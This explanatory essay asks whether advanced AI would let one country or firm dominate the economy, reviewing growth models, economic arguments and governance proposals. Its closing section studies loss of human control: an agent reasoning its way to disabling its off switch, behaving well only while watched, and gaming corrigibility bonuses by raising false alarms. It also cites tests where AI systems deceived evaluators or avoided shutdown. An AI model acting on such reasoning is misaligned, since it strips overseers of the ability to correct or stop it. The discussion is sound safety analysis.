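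A leader's own companies would spread its technology too. An American AI company, for example, would want to sell its services to German factories, which have machines and skilled workers that the AI could direct. The sale would make the company richer, but it would also put new robots in Germany, where other firms could study them. To outgrow the rest of the world, the American government would have to forbid many sales that raise American output. Davidson doubts that it would do this by default, because the policy would make Americans poorer in the short run and conflict with values that many of them hold.

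He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power with the help of AI might also try.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the leader might not need to block anything. Spying, leaking and taking products apart happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace and a foreign firm needs a year to copy a product, the leader makes a century's worth of ordinary progress in the meantime, and the copy is obsolete when it appears. A six-month lead would equal about 50 years of progress at the old pace. Leaks would also become rarer, because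 AI systems would do the secret work, leaving few people to bribe.

Davidson answered that AI could speed up copying as much as invention, and that copying is easier because the copier starts with clues. He was assuming that followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, or could buy access to it, while Kokotajlo was assuming they would have only human engineers or much weaker AI. Davidson conceded that in a very fast takeoff, a country six months behind might well copy too slowly.

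They still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expected progress in AI software to slow eventually, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots took many more years, those countries would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the software progress. Unless other countries attacked the leader or imposed a very strong embargo, he thought it would have more than half of the world's useful capital before anyone caught up. Their dispute depends largely on how soon robots could build more robots, and neither had direct evidence of that.

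Outgrowing the rest of the world economically would also not be enough to control it if nuclear deterrence held. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to North Korea. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this but suggested that a large enough technological lead might eventually remove a rival's ability to strike back.

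### One company against the world

A company could refuse sales that help its rivals more easily than a country could, because a company is easier to coordinate. But it would start out much smaller. Davidson supposes that one company gains a monopoly on the best AI, and with it nearly all of the world's effective cognitive labour. That company would still need machines, factories and robots. He estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy.

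The company would therefore have to build capital that builds more capital before a rival's AI caught up. Davidson assumes it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to grow it. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Davidson estimates that it would be about a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else builds anything. He later added a note that the relevant moment comes after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when doubling times might be much shorter. This made the scenario more plausible to him.

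He still considers it unlikely, because the company would have to establish a strong monopoly, develop self-replicating physical technology very quickly, and avoid government intervention throughout. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene because industrial capacity on that scale can produce weapons.

The company might also have to share its gains with firms whose skills it needed. Davidson argued to Kokotajlo that ASML could wait six months and make a deal with the next AI company. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent system would find a way around ASML, for example by outbidding it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson replied that rebuilding ASML's capacity from those parts would take many months, because ASML had built it up from years of its suppliers' output. But he agreed that ASML would lose most of its bargaining power if the leading company could stop others from developing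 comparable AI.

### RAND's two-bloc model

Davidson's equation gives the larger economy an advantage by assumption, since growth depends on output and nothing else. Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND leaves it open whether a lead grows or shrinks. It has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- *technology* (Δ*x*), or how good each bloc's AI is;
- *deployment* (Δ*z*), or how much of the economy's work the AI does;
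- *hardware* (Δ*h*), such as chips, data centres and power;
- *capital* (Δ*κ*), or everything else that produces output, such as factories and roads.

Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means that the blocs are equal, a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. Together the gaps in capital, technology and deployment determine the gap in income per person:

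Δ*y* = 0.3Δ*κ* + 0.7(Δ*x* + Δ*z*).

Three equations give the speed at which the technology, deployment and hardware gaps change:

- change in Δ*x* = *φ* + *λx*Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z*
- change in Δ*z* = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λz*Δ*z* − *τ*(Δ*z* − Δ*h*)
- change in Δ*h* = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λh*Δ*h*

The first term in each equation is a head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The *λ* terms give the rate at which each gap grows or shrinks when nothing else affects it. A negative rate means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology.

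The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. The leader learns from using its AI, so deployment improves technology (*β*). Better technology is worth deploying more widely (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). The *τ* term slows deployment when deployment exceeds what the available hardware can support, and is zero otherwise. During such a shortage, the leader learns only from the deployment its hardware can support.

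Capital adjusts either quickly, with investment following productivity at once, or slowly, with the capital gap moving 7 to 12% of the way toward the income gap each year.

### How shrinking gaps can widen together

A simple example includes only the gaps in technology and deployment, and assumes that the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at a rate of 0.2 a year, halving in about three and a half years, but also adds 0.25 times its own size to the other gap each year. If both gaps equal 1, each loses 0.2 a year and gains 0.25, so both widen by 5% a year.

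The 5% annual growth applies to the logarithm of the ratio between the leader and its rival, so the ratio itself grows at an increasing rate. If the leader starts at twice its rival's level on both measures, it will be at four times the rival's level after 14 years and 16 times after 28. With cross-effects of 0.15 instead of 0.25, the combined rate would be −0.05 and both gaps would close.

A leader that starts ahead only in technology also pulls ahead in deployment. Its technology lead shrinks for a little over four years while the deployment gap opens, and then both gaps widen. A government that watched only the technology gap during those years would think the follower was catching up.

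In general, when both own rates are negative, the gaps widen if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *λx* × *λz*. That condition holds here, since 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Sytsma calls this loop a *development flywheel*. It can produce a lasting lead even if AI never speeds up its own improvement and the follower copies at a steady rate.

A hardware shortage limits how far the leader can deploy its AI, but the leader also has more income to spend on hardware. The new hardware lets it deploy more AI, learn more from it and earn more, while the follower cannot afford to keep up. Unlike UberTool's plan, which depended on secret tools, this loop can work even if the follower fully understands the technology. Slow capital adjustment gives the follower more time, but when hardware is plentiful, the delay cannot make a widening gap narrow.

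### Results of the simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. On average across his scenarios, the blocs returned towards equality in 21% of runs and diverged without reaching extreme gaps in another 28%. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

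A 100-fold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With that gap, if the leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, one year's spending would equal ten years of the follower's entire output. In the milder divergent runs, the leader's income averaged only about 30% above the follower's after 20 years, which is far from economic dominance in the strict sense.

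A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. The gap reached 100-fold in 39% of runs with slow capital and a three-month head start, and in 62% of runs with fast capital and a two-year head start. But the share of runs that converged stayed near 20% in every scenario. The rates determined whether a lead lasted, and the length of the head start mainly affected how large the lead became.

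The percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important range, for technology's own rate, runs from −0.30 to +0.50. A positive value means that AI progress reinforces itself, so a lead in technology widens on its own. Uniform draws from this range are positive 62.5% of the time, and in this model a positive value is enough to make the blocs diverge.

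Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included self-reinforcing progress. Roughly 78% of all runs with such progress reached that gap, compared with about 5% of runs without it. For someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development, the model therefore supports a much lower figure than its headline 51%.

To get the upper end of the range, +0.50, Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after copying and leaks. Multiplying 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives about 0.53, which he rounds down. He chose a quarter for simplicity, but this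 share is the uncertain quantity that Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about.

### Whether a follower could stop the leader

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income is five times its own. *Full-stack denial* combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of hardware. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar policies to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

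| Policy and type of AI progress | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-reinforcing | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial, not self-reinforcing | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, self-reinforcing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, not self-reinforcing | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that comes from deployment and investment, because it interrupts the loop in several places. If AI progress reinforces itself, most of the gap comes from how fast the technology itself improves, and even strong denial delays the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helps, as strong denial at the first signs of a lead prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps under self-reinforcing progress. The figures for progress that doesn't reinforce itself are less reliable, because they come from only about 80 runs.

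The model represents these policies only as changes to its rates. It assumes that the leader doesn't retaliate or find other suppliers. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might also lack the means for strong denial. The model leaves out trade in goods between the blocs, so it cannot show how much the follower would gain by buying the leader's products.

Two other simplifications favour lasting leads. First, the rates stay constant, although followers might copy harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that this could make the gap very large but finite, rather than endlessly widening. Second, he assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so the need for human workers never limits production. When he relaxes this assumption, extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work. A lasting lead remains possible but might take longer to appear.

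Both arguments depend just as much on the assumption that people control the AI. Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably pursue their operators' aims and remain under human oversight, and he says that his findings are conditional on this. Dai's argument requires the AI's aims to match its owner's even more closely. The firm he describes can outgrow its rivals because every copy of the AI shares the chief executive's aims, and it would lose this advantage if the copies had different aims.

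## The case that most of the gains would go to others

Dai, Davidson and Sytsma all describe a leader that keeps enough of its gains to reinvest them. People who doubt that advanced AI would bring dominance think most of the gains would instead go to customers through lower prices, to whoever uses AI most widely, to the owners of whatever stays scarce, or to governments.

### How much innovators keep

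In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the people and firms that introduce it. He treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of making something. At first the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit, because it cuts its price by less than its costs fell. Then imitators arrive, the price falls further, and the extra profit shrinks.

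Nordhaus compared this model with productivity and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept much of the savings from their innovations, decades of rising productivity would have left large profits above the normal return on capital. But he found that these extra profits added only about 0.19 percentage points a year to the return. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the savings at first and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, they get about 2.2% of its value, and consumers get nearly all the rest.

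To see how 7% becomes 2.2%, suppose an invention saves society 100 a year forever. The innovator keeps 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second, 4.5 in the third, and so on. At a discount rate of 9% a year, which roughly reproduces Nordhaus's result, the total savings are worth about 1,210 today and the innovator's share about 26. The table repeats the calculation for firms that start with a larger share or lose it more slowly.

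| Share kept in the first year | Lifetime share if it shrinks 20% a year | Lifetime share if it shrinks 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 32% |
| 90% | 28% | 58% |

Only a firm that starts with almost all of the value and then holds off imitators for many years keeps more than half.

An AI company that sells labour might start near the bottom row of the table. Suppose a bookkeeper costs an employer $50,000 a year and an AI that does the same work costs $5,000 to run. If only one company could supply that AI, it could charge almost $50,000 and keep nearly the whole saving. But if a rival has an equally good system that costs $7,000 to run, the first company can charge no more than about $7,000. It keeps $2,000 of the $45,000 saved, or about 4%, and the employer keeps the rest. Nordhaus's low figure therefore applies to AI labour if several firms can supply it, but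 not if only one can.

People who expect dominance can also object that Nordhaus averaged over thousands of ordinary innovations, which tells us little about an exceptional one. A firm that used its AI only in its own businesses and gave outsiders no access to it might hold off imitators for longer than his innovators did. And if AI doubled world output from $110 trillion, even 2.2% of the increase would be $2.4 trillion a year, far more than any company earns today. But that would be only about 1% of the doubled economy, and Nordhaus's 2.2% is the share for all innovators together.

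### Who puts the technology to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that inventing a general-purpose technology matters less to a country's power than using it widely. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he contrasts this with the view that countries rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools through many American industries. In the 1980s, Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. It never did, and the United States spread computers more widely.

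Ding attributes much of the difference to "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers, who adapt new technology to particular trades. These engineers could matter more than the best laboratory. For example, if one country's AI raises productivity by 50% wherever firms use it, but they use it in only a tenth of the economy, output rises by 5%. If a second country's AI is worse and raises productivity by only 30%, but firms use it in 40% of the economy, output rises by 12%.

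This argument is stronger against dominance by the inventor than against dominance by a country, because a country that adopted AI much more widely than the others could still pull ahead. RAND's model allows for this, since deployment is one of its four gaps and feeds back into technology.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who cite Ding, explain why adoption takes so long. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organizations to use the products. Each step has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed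 how they hired, trained and organized workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but was no help in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what an organization knows is not written down, so developers may have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

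These delays give rivals time to catch up. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months. If a hospital needs five years to reorganize around AI, a company's six-month lead is worth little, because by the time the hospital is ready, several suppliers will offer what the leader had at the start.

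In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will change. A more direct reply is that most of the limits they identify on the speed of adoption arise because people have to learn new habits and redesign their workplaces. An AI that could do a remote worker's job through ordinary email and software would require much less of this redesign. New firms staffed by AI could also replace old firms without waiting for them to adapt, though the new firms would still need permits, customers and physical equipment.

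Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, and they reject scenarios of very rapid progress. They also decline to predict what would follow the advanced but limited AI they describe. Their argument is therefore more about whether the leader's tools would stay limited than about what a leader could do with an AI workforce without those limits, a question they don't claim to have answered.

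### The tasks that remain hard

Even if everyone adopted AI at once, output might rise less than the technology's abilities suggest. Suppose a carpenter spends four hours building a table and four hours delivering it, so she sells one table a day. If building became instantaneous, she could still sell only two tables a day, because each delivery would take four hours.

The same example shows a limit on what the best technology is worth. A machine that made building ten times as fast would let her sell about 1.8 tables a day. An infinitely fast machine would raise that to 2, which is 10% more. If the first machine were on sale, the owner of the infinitely fast one could charge little more for it.

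The economist Charles Jones calls tasks like delivery "weak links". He observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, computers and the internet.

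Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Let *s* be the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for. Let *σ* be the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential and no amount of one can fully replace another. Output is then multiplied by

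(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

The table shows the resulting increase in output.

| What machines automate | Share of costs | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work | one-third | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, machines that were infinitely productive at all cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth, and even 95% automation would multiply output by only about 3.6. They suggest the last 5% might include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

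The numbers are small partly because the formula assumes that nothing else changes. It leaves displaced workers idle, whereas the carpenter doubled her output by moving from building to delivery. If everyone who had done cognitive work could do the remaining tasks as productively as the workers and machines already on them, those tasks would have 50% more resources. Output would then rise by nearly 80% instead of a fifth. The real figure would be lower, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but it could be well above a fifth.

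In a March 2026 draft, whose numbers they call preliminary, Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas and automation speed each other up. When they assume that machines keep improving as they have across American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. When they assume instead that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

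People who expect dominance think that even the fast case is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The disagreement is also partly about robots. If robots let an AI company automate the wiring and the deliveries too, few weak links may remain, and in Jones and Tonetti's own model growth explodes once the last one is gone.

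If growth were slow, one country or firm could still gain on the others, but it would do so without the rapid growth that turned a 14-year lead into a 128-fold lead in Davidson's example.

### Who owns what stays scarce

If AI labour becomes cheap, the income moves to whatever is still in short supply. Jones writes in lecture slides for the same essay that the bottlenecks "earn high returns". Computers are a precedent. They spread everywhere, but their prices fell so fast that income from information technology has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5% of American value added since the mid-1980s.

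Some of the gains can go to workers, if they do the tasks that remain a bottleneck. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Radiologists also do other tasks, which become more valuable as reading scans gets cheaper. Drivers for ride-hailing firms have less protection, because a self-driving car might do everything they do.

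Suppliers can also collect most of the income from AI. If several AI companies have equally good models that each do $10 worth of work in an hour on a chip, and chips are scarce, the companies will bid the price of a chip-hour up to almost $10. Most of the income will then go to whoever owns the chips. A company whose model does $15 worth of work in the same hour can outbid the others at just over $10 and keep almost $5. If electricity were scarce instead, most of the income would go to the owners of power stations. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

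A leader could try to buy the bottlenecks or design around them, as Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent system to do with ASML. Land would be harder to replace than chips. Buying an input at a price that reflects its scarcity gives the seller the expected gains, so the leader would have to buy before others realized how valuable the input would become.

Thomas Piketty argued that wealth inequality keeps growing unless something stops it. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, but in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he could be right about the future. In the past, every additional machine needed people to work with it. As machines multiplied, workers became relatively scarce, so wages rose and the return on yet more machines fell. This would no longer happen if robots and AI could replace people at everything.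 Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and those who saved the most and earned the best returns would keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

This would concentrate wealth, but not necessarily in the hands of whoever controls the best AI. Power stations, mines, factories and data centres would all earn money for their many owners. If all owners reinvested the same share of their earnings, an AI company would gain on the others only if it earned a higher return. One reason some owners might, according to Trammell and Patel, is that the best returns may increasingly come from private companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be about ten times as large after 50 years.

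Some critics doubt that human work would lose its value. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep wanting things from other people, even when machines could supply them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, among others, objected to the assumption that human property rights would survive in such a world.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's long-run share of income depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, the share rises to 100%, as Trammell and Patel expect. If 3% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to zero, because automated work becomes so plentiful that almost nobody pays for it. When the model continues the historical pattern of private business, growth is almost the same in both cases for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth statistics alone which outcome was coming.

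### What governments could take

A government can tax rent heavily without stopping production, because rent is by definition income beyond what the owner needs to keep producing. Norway taxes profits from its offshore oil at 78%, and companies still drill there. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Jones also notes that a world transformed by AI would have enormous wealth to redistribute.

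Oil fields can't move abroad, however, while an AI company can shift its profits and build its next data centre elsewhere. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a steeply progressive, internationally coordinated tax on capital. Any country that stayed out could attract the capital the others were trying to tax.

Governments can also break up a dominant firm. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller held shares in all of them and became richer as the shares rose in value, so the break-up reduced his control over the oil business but not his wealth. A court could do more to an AI company, because it could give every successor a full copy of the model, whereas a refinery can go to only one.

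Seizure is the most drastic option. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. But a government may be able to direct a company without owning it. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, and rumours of licences for AI developers. They also cite the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. They think such measures have serious drawbacks and prefer to make society more resilient, but their examples show that governments can already put pressure on AI companies.

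Speed is the main difficulty. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025 but did not break up the company. Davidson's hypothetical company, whose capital doubles every month, would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. To stop it, a government would have to rely on emergency powers or on rules it had already passed.

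A government that seizes the leading AI would then control it. That would protect its own country from a dominant company, but other countries would face a rival with both the AI and an army. Taxes and antitrust law wouldn't help them, because no higher authority could tax a dominant state or break it up. This last argument against dominance is therefore much stronger for companies than for countries.

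### Promises made in advance

Before they have any gains, companies could also commit to sharing them. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company might agree early on, while such profits still look unlikely, because the promise has a low expected cost and earns it goodwill.

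The report gives an example schedule that works like income-tax bands. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at $110 trillion, a company with $100 billion in profit would owe nothing. One with $3 trillion would owe about $390 billion, or 13% of its profit.

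The clause would spread income more than power. A company that owed $390 billion would keep $2.6 trillion and still decide what its AI did. A company that put most of its income into research, as people who expect dominance envision, could report modest profits while its lead grew. A company that owed such large sums might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

OpenAI adopted a stricter limit and later dropped it. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under its original nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would replace this structure with ordinary shares. He said the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

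OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares. It also got a warrant to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit gains or loses from replacing the caps with a 26% stake depends on how much OpenAI is worth. Suppose investors and employees could have claimed up to $2 trillion under the caps, with the nonprofit paid last. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, and a 26% stake would give it $260 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the old rules would have given the nonprofit $8 trillion, and a 26% stake would give it $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant added. In this example, the change costs the nonprofit the most if OpenAI comes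 close to dominating the economy, which is the case the cap was meant for.

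## The case that advanced AI would not stay under human direction

Davidson's growth equation and Jones's weak links give very different estimates of what an owner of advanced AI could gain, but both leave out the possibility that the AI stops taking the owner's orders. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of powerful technologies, thinks no owner could keep a superintelligence under control. Aguirre (2025) writes in *Control Inversion* that a tool gives its user power, but that AI will increasingly "absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He expects that the first company or state to build a superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all".

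A firm that hands its purchasing, then its pricing and then its hiring to an AI may get richer, but at each step its managers can do less without the AI. By contrast, a mine owner who used a steam engine could pump more water and stayed in charge of his mine.

### Five conditions for control

Aguirre says that people have meaningful control of a system only if it meets five conditions. The table applies them to an imaginary bank whose AI decides who gets a loan.

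| Condition | What people can do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what the system does and why | Managers can find out why it refused a shopkeeper |
| Goal modification | Change what it aims at | They can tell it to prefer safe loans to profitable ones |
| Behavioural boundaries | Limit what it may do | They can forbid loans above $1 million |
| Decision override | Reverse a particular decision | They can lend to the shopkeeper anyway |
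| Emergency shutdown | Turn it off | They can stop all lending at once |

The conditions depend on one another. Managers who can't tell which refusals were mistakes don't know which ones to override. The off switch is also of little use to them if the bank would collapse without the AI.

None of the five conditions requires the system to share anyone's aims. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), Aguirre points out that parents try hard to keep their children safe but are not under the children's control. He thinks people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, so human survival would probably depend on alignment.

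The comparison with a fern and General Motors is imperfect because people, unlike the fern, would design the system they were trying to control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar point, saying that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if given the choice, but that people will control many aspects of how they build and empower new agents. Aguirre doubts that this advantage would be enough. He thinks that a superintelligence with other aims would outmanoeuvre people, that even a friendly one would be too fast and complex for them to direct, and that competition would push companies to give up control anyway.

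### Why an agent might resist shutdown

People would have to outmanoeuvre an AI only if it had some reason to oppose them. The usual argument that it would have one relies on instrumental goals and has five steps:

1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Staying switched on, having money and keeping its present goal all help with almost any goal.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to secure these things, even if nobody told it to.
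4. People who can turn it off, take its money or change its goal threaten them.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to weaken those people once it expects to succeed.

Imagine software that runs a parcel-sorting machine and gets one point for each parcel it sorts. It can sort 1,000 parcels in a month, but there is a 30% chance that managers will turn it off halfway through, so it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 500 = 850 points. If it could disable the off switch in the time it takes to sort 20 parcels, it would get 980. The software therefore scores higher by preventing people from stopping it, even though the scoring rule gives no points for staying on.

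Now suppose the managers might notice, in which case they would turn the software off immediately and it would get nothing. Disabling the switch is then worth 980 multiplied by the chance that they don't notice, which is more than 850 only if the chance that they notice is below about 13%. Software that followed this rule would leave the switch alone while its managers watched it closely, so they could learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do when they stopped.

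Aguirre compares advanced AI systems to companies. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep the Future Human, he writes that companies pursuing profit also acquire political power to weaken regulation, become secretive, and undermine research that shows their products do harm. He also cites tests in which existing AI systems deceived evaluators or tried to avoid shutdown.

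*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that an agent that repeatedly finds power useful during training could come to seek it for its own sake, as some people do. The paper's overall case rests on three premises that it calls plausible but not certain: developers will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, imperfectly controlled agents will be easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people.

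The first step may be the weakest, because an AI need not pursue one goal over a long period. If the sorting software's only goal were to sort the parcel in front of it, disabling the switch would only waste time. But a company that wants an AI to run a factory for a year needs it to plan for the year, and an early shutdown would prevent more of what such a system is trying to achieve.

### The search for a neutral off switch

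Engineers might avoid the problem by writing a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong looked for one in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a scoring rule under which an agent would

- shut down when someone pressed a button;
- do nothing to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- do nothing to get someone to press it;
- build only helpers and successors that also obeyed the button;
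- otherwise do its normal work.

None of the rules they examined achieved all of this.

A fixed reward for shutting down would not reliably keep an AI agent from interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from its normal work. If it gets 50 points for shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it gets 150, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. A reward of exactly 100 makes it indifferent, but only until the expected value of its work changes. If a new contract raises that value to 120, the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown.

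Armstrong had proposed a bonus that adjusts itself. Let *p* be the chance that someone presses the button. Let *W* be the agent's average score when nobody does, and *S* its average score for shutting down when somebody does. Without a bonus, the agent expects (1 − *p*)*W* + *pS*. If it also gets a bonus of *W* − *S* whenever someone presses the button, it expects

(1 − *p*)*W* + *p*(*S* + *W* − *S*) = *W*.

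The chance *p* drops out, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

But the agent can still gain by influencing *when* people press the button. Suppose a trading agent earns 150 points in a month when the market rises and 50 when it falls, and each is equally likely. If button presses are unrelated to the market, *W* is 100. If the agent raises a false alarm whenever the market falls, to make its operators shut it down, the only months without a press are good ones. *W* then rises to 150, and the bonus rewards the agent as if every month had been good. Soares and his co-authors call this "managing the news".

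They also considered calculating the bonus from what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, whatever the real reason for the press. This removes the reward for false alarms, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. If the button's wire broke and the agent would lose one point by fixing it, the agent would leave it broken. It would also have no reason to make sure the helpers it builds obey the button.

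They left the problem open but did not prove that it has no solution, and other researchers have since proposed different designs. Their analysis also applies most directly to an agent that maximises a score someone has written down. Developers train today's language models on examples and feedback, so even with a formula for a corrigible goal, they would still need a way to instil it.

### The chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

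An AI that tried to be a good employee might still be impossible to direct if it worked much faster than its boss. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her rapidly growing company. A year at the company feels to her like about a week. If she sleeps for what feels to her like eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the company.

In *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes an analogy for human control of advanced AI, in which a company's leader takes weeks to answer her staff. The staff mean well, but they can't wait that long for every answer, so they develop procedures that bypass her and let the company run at its own speed. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

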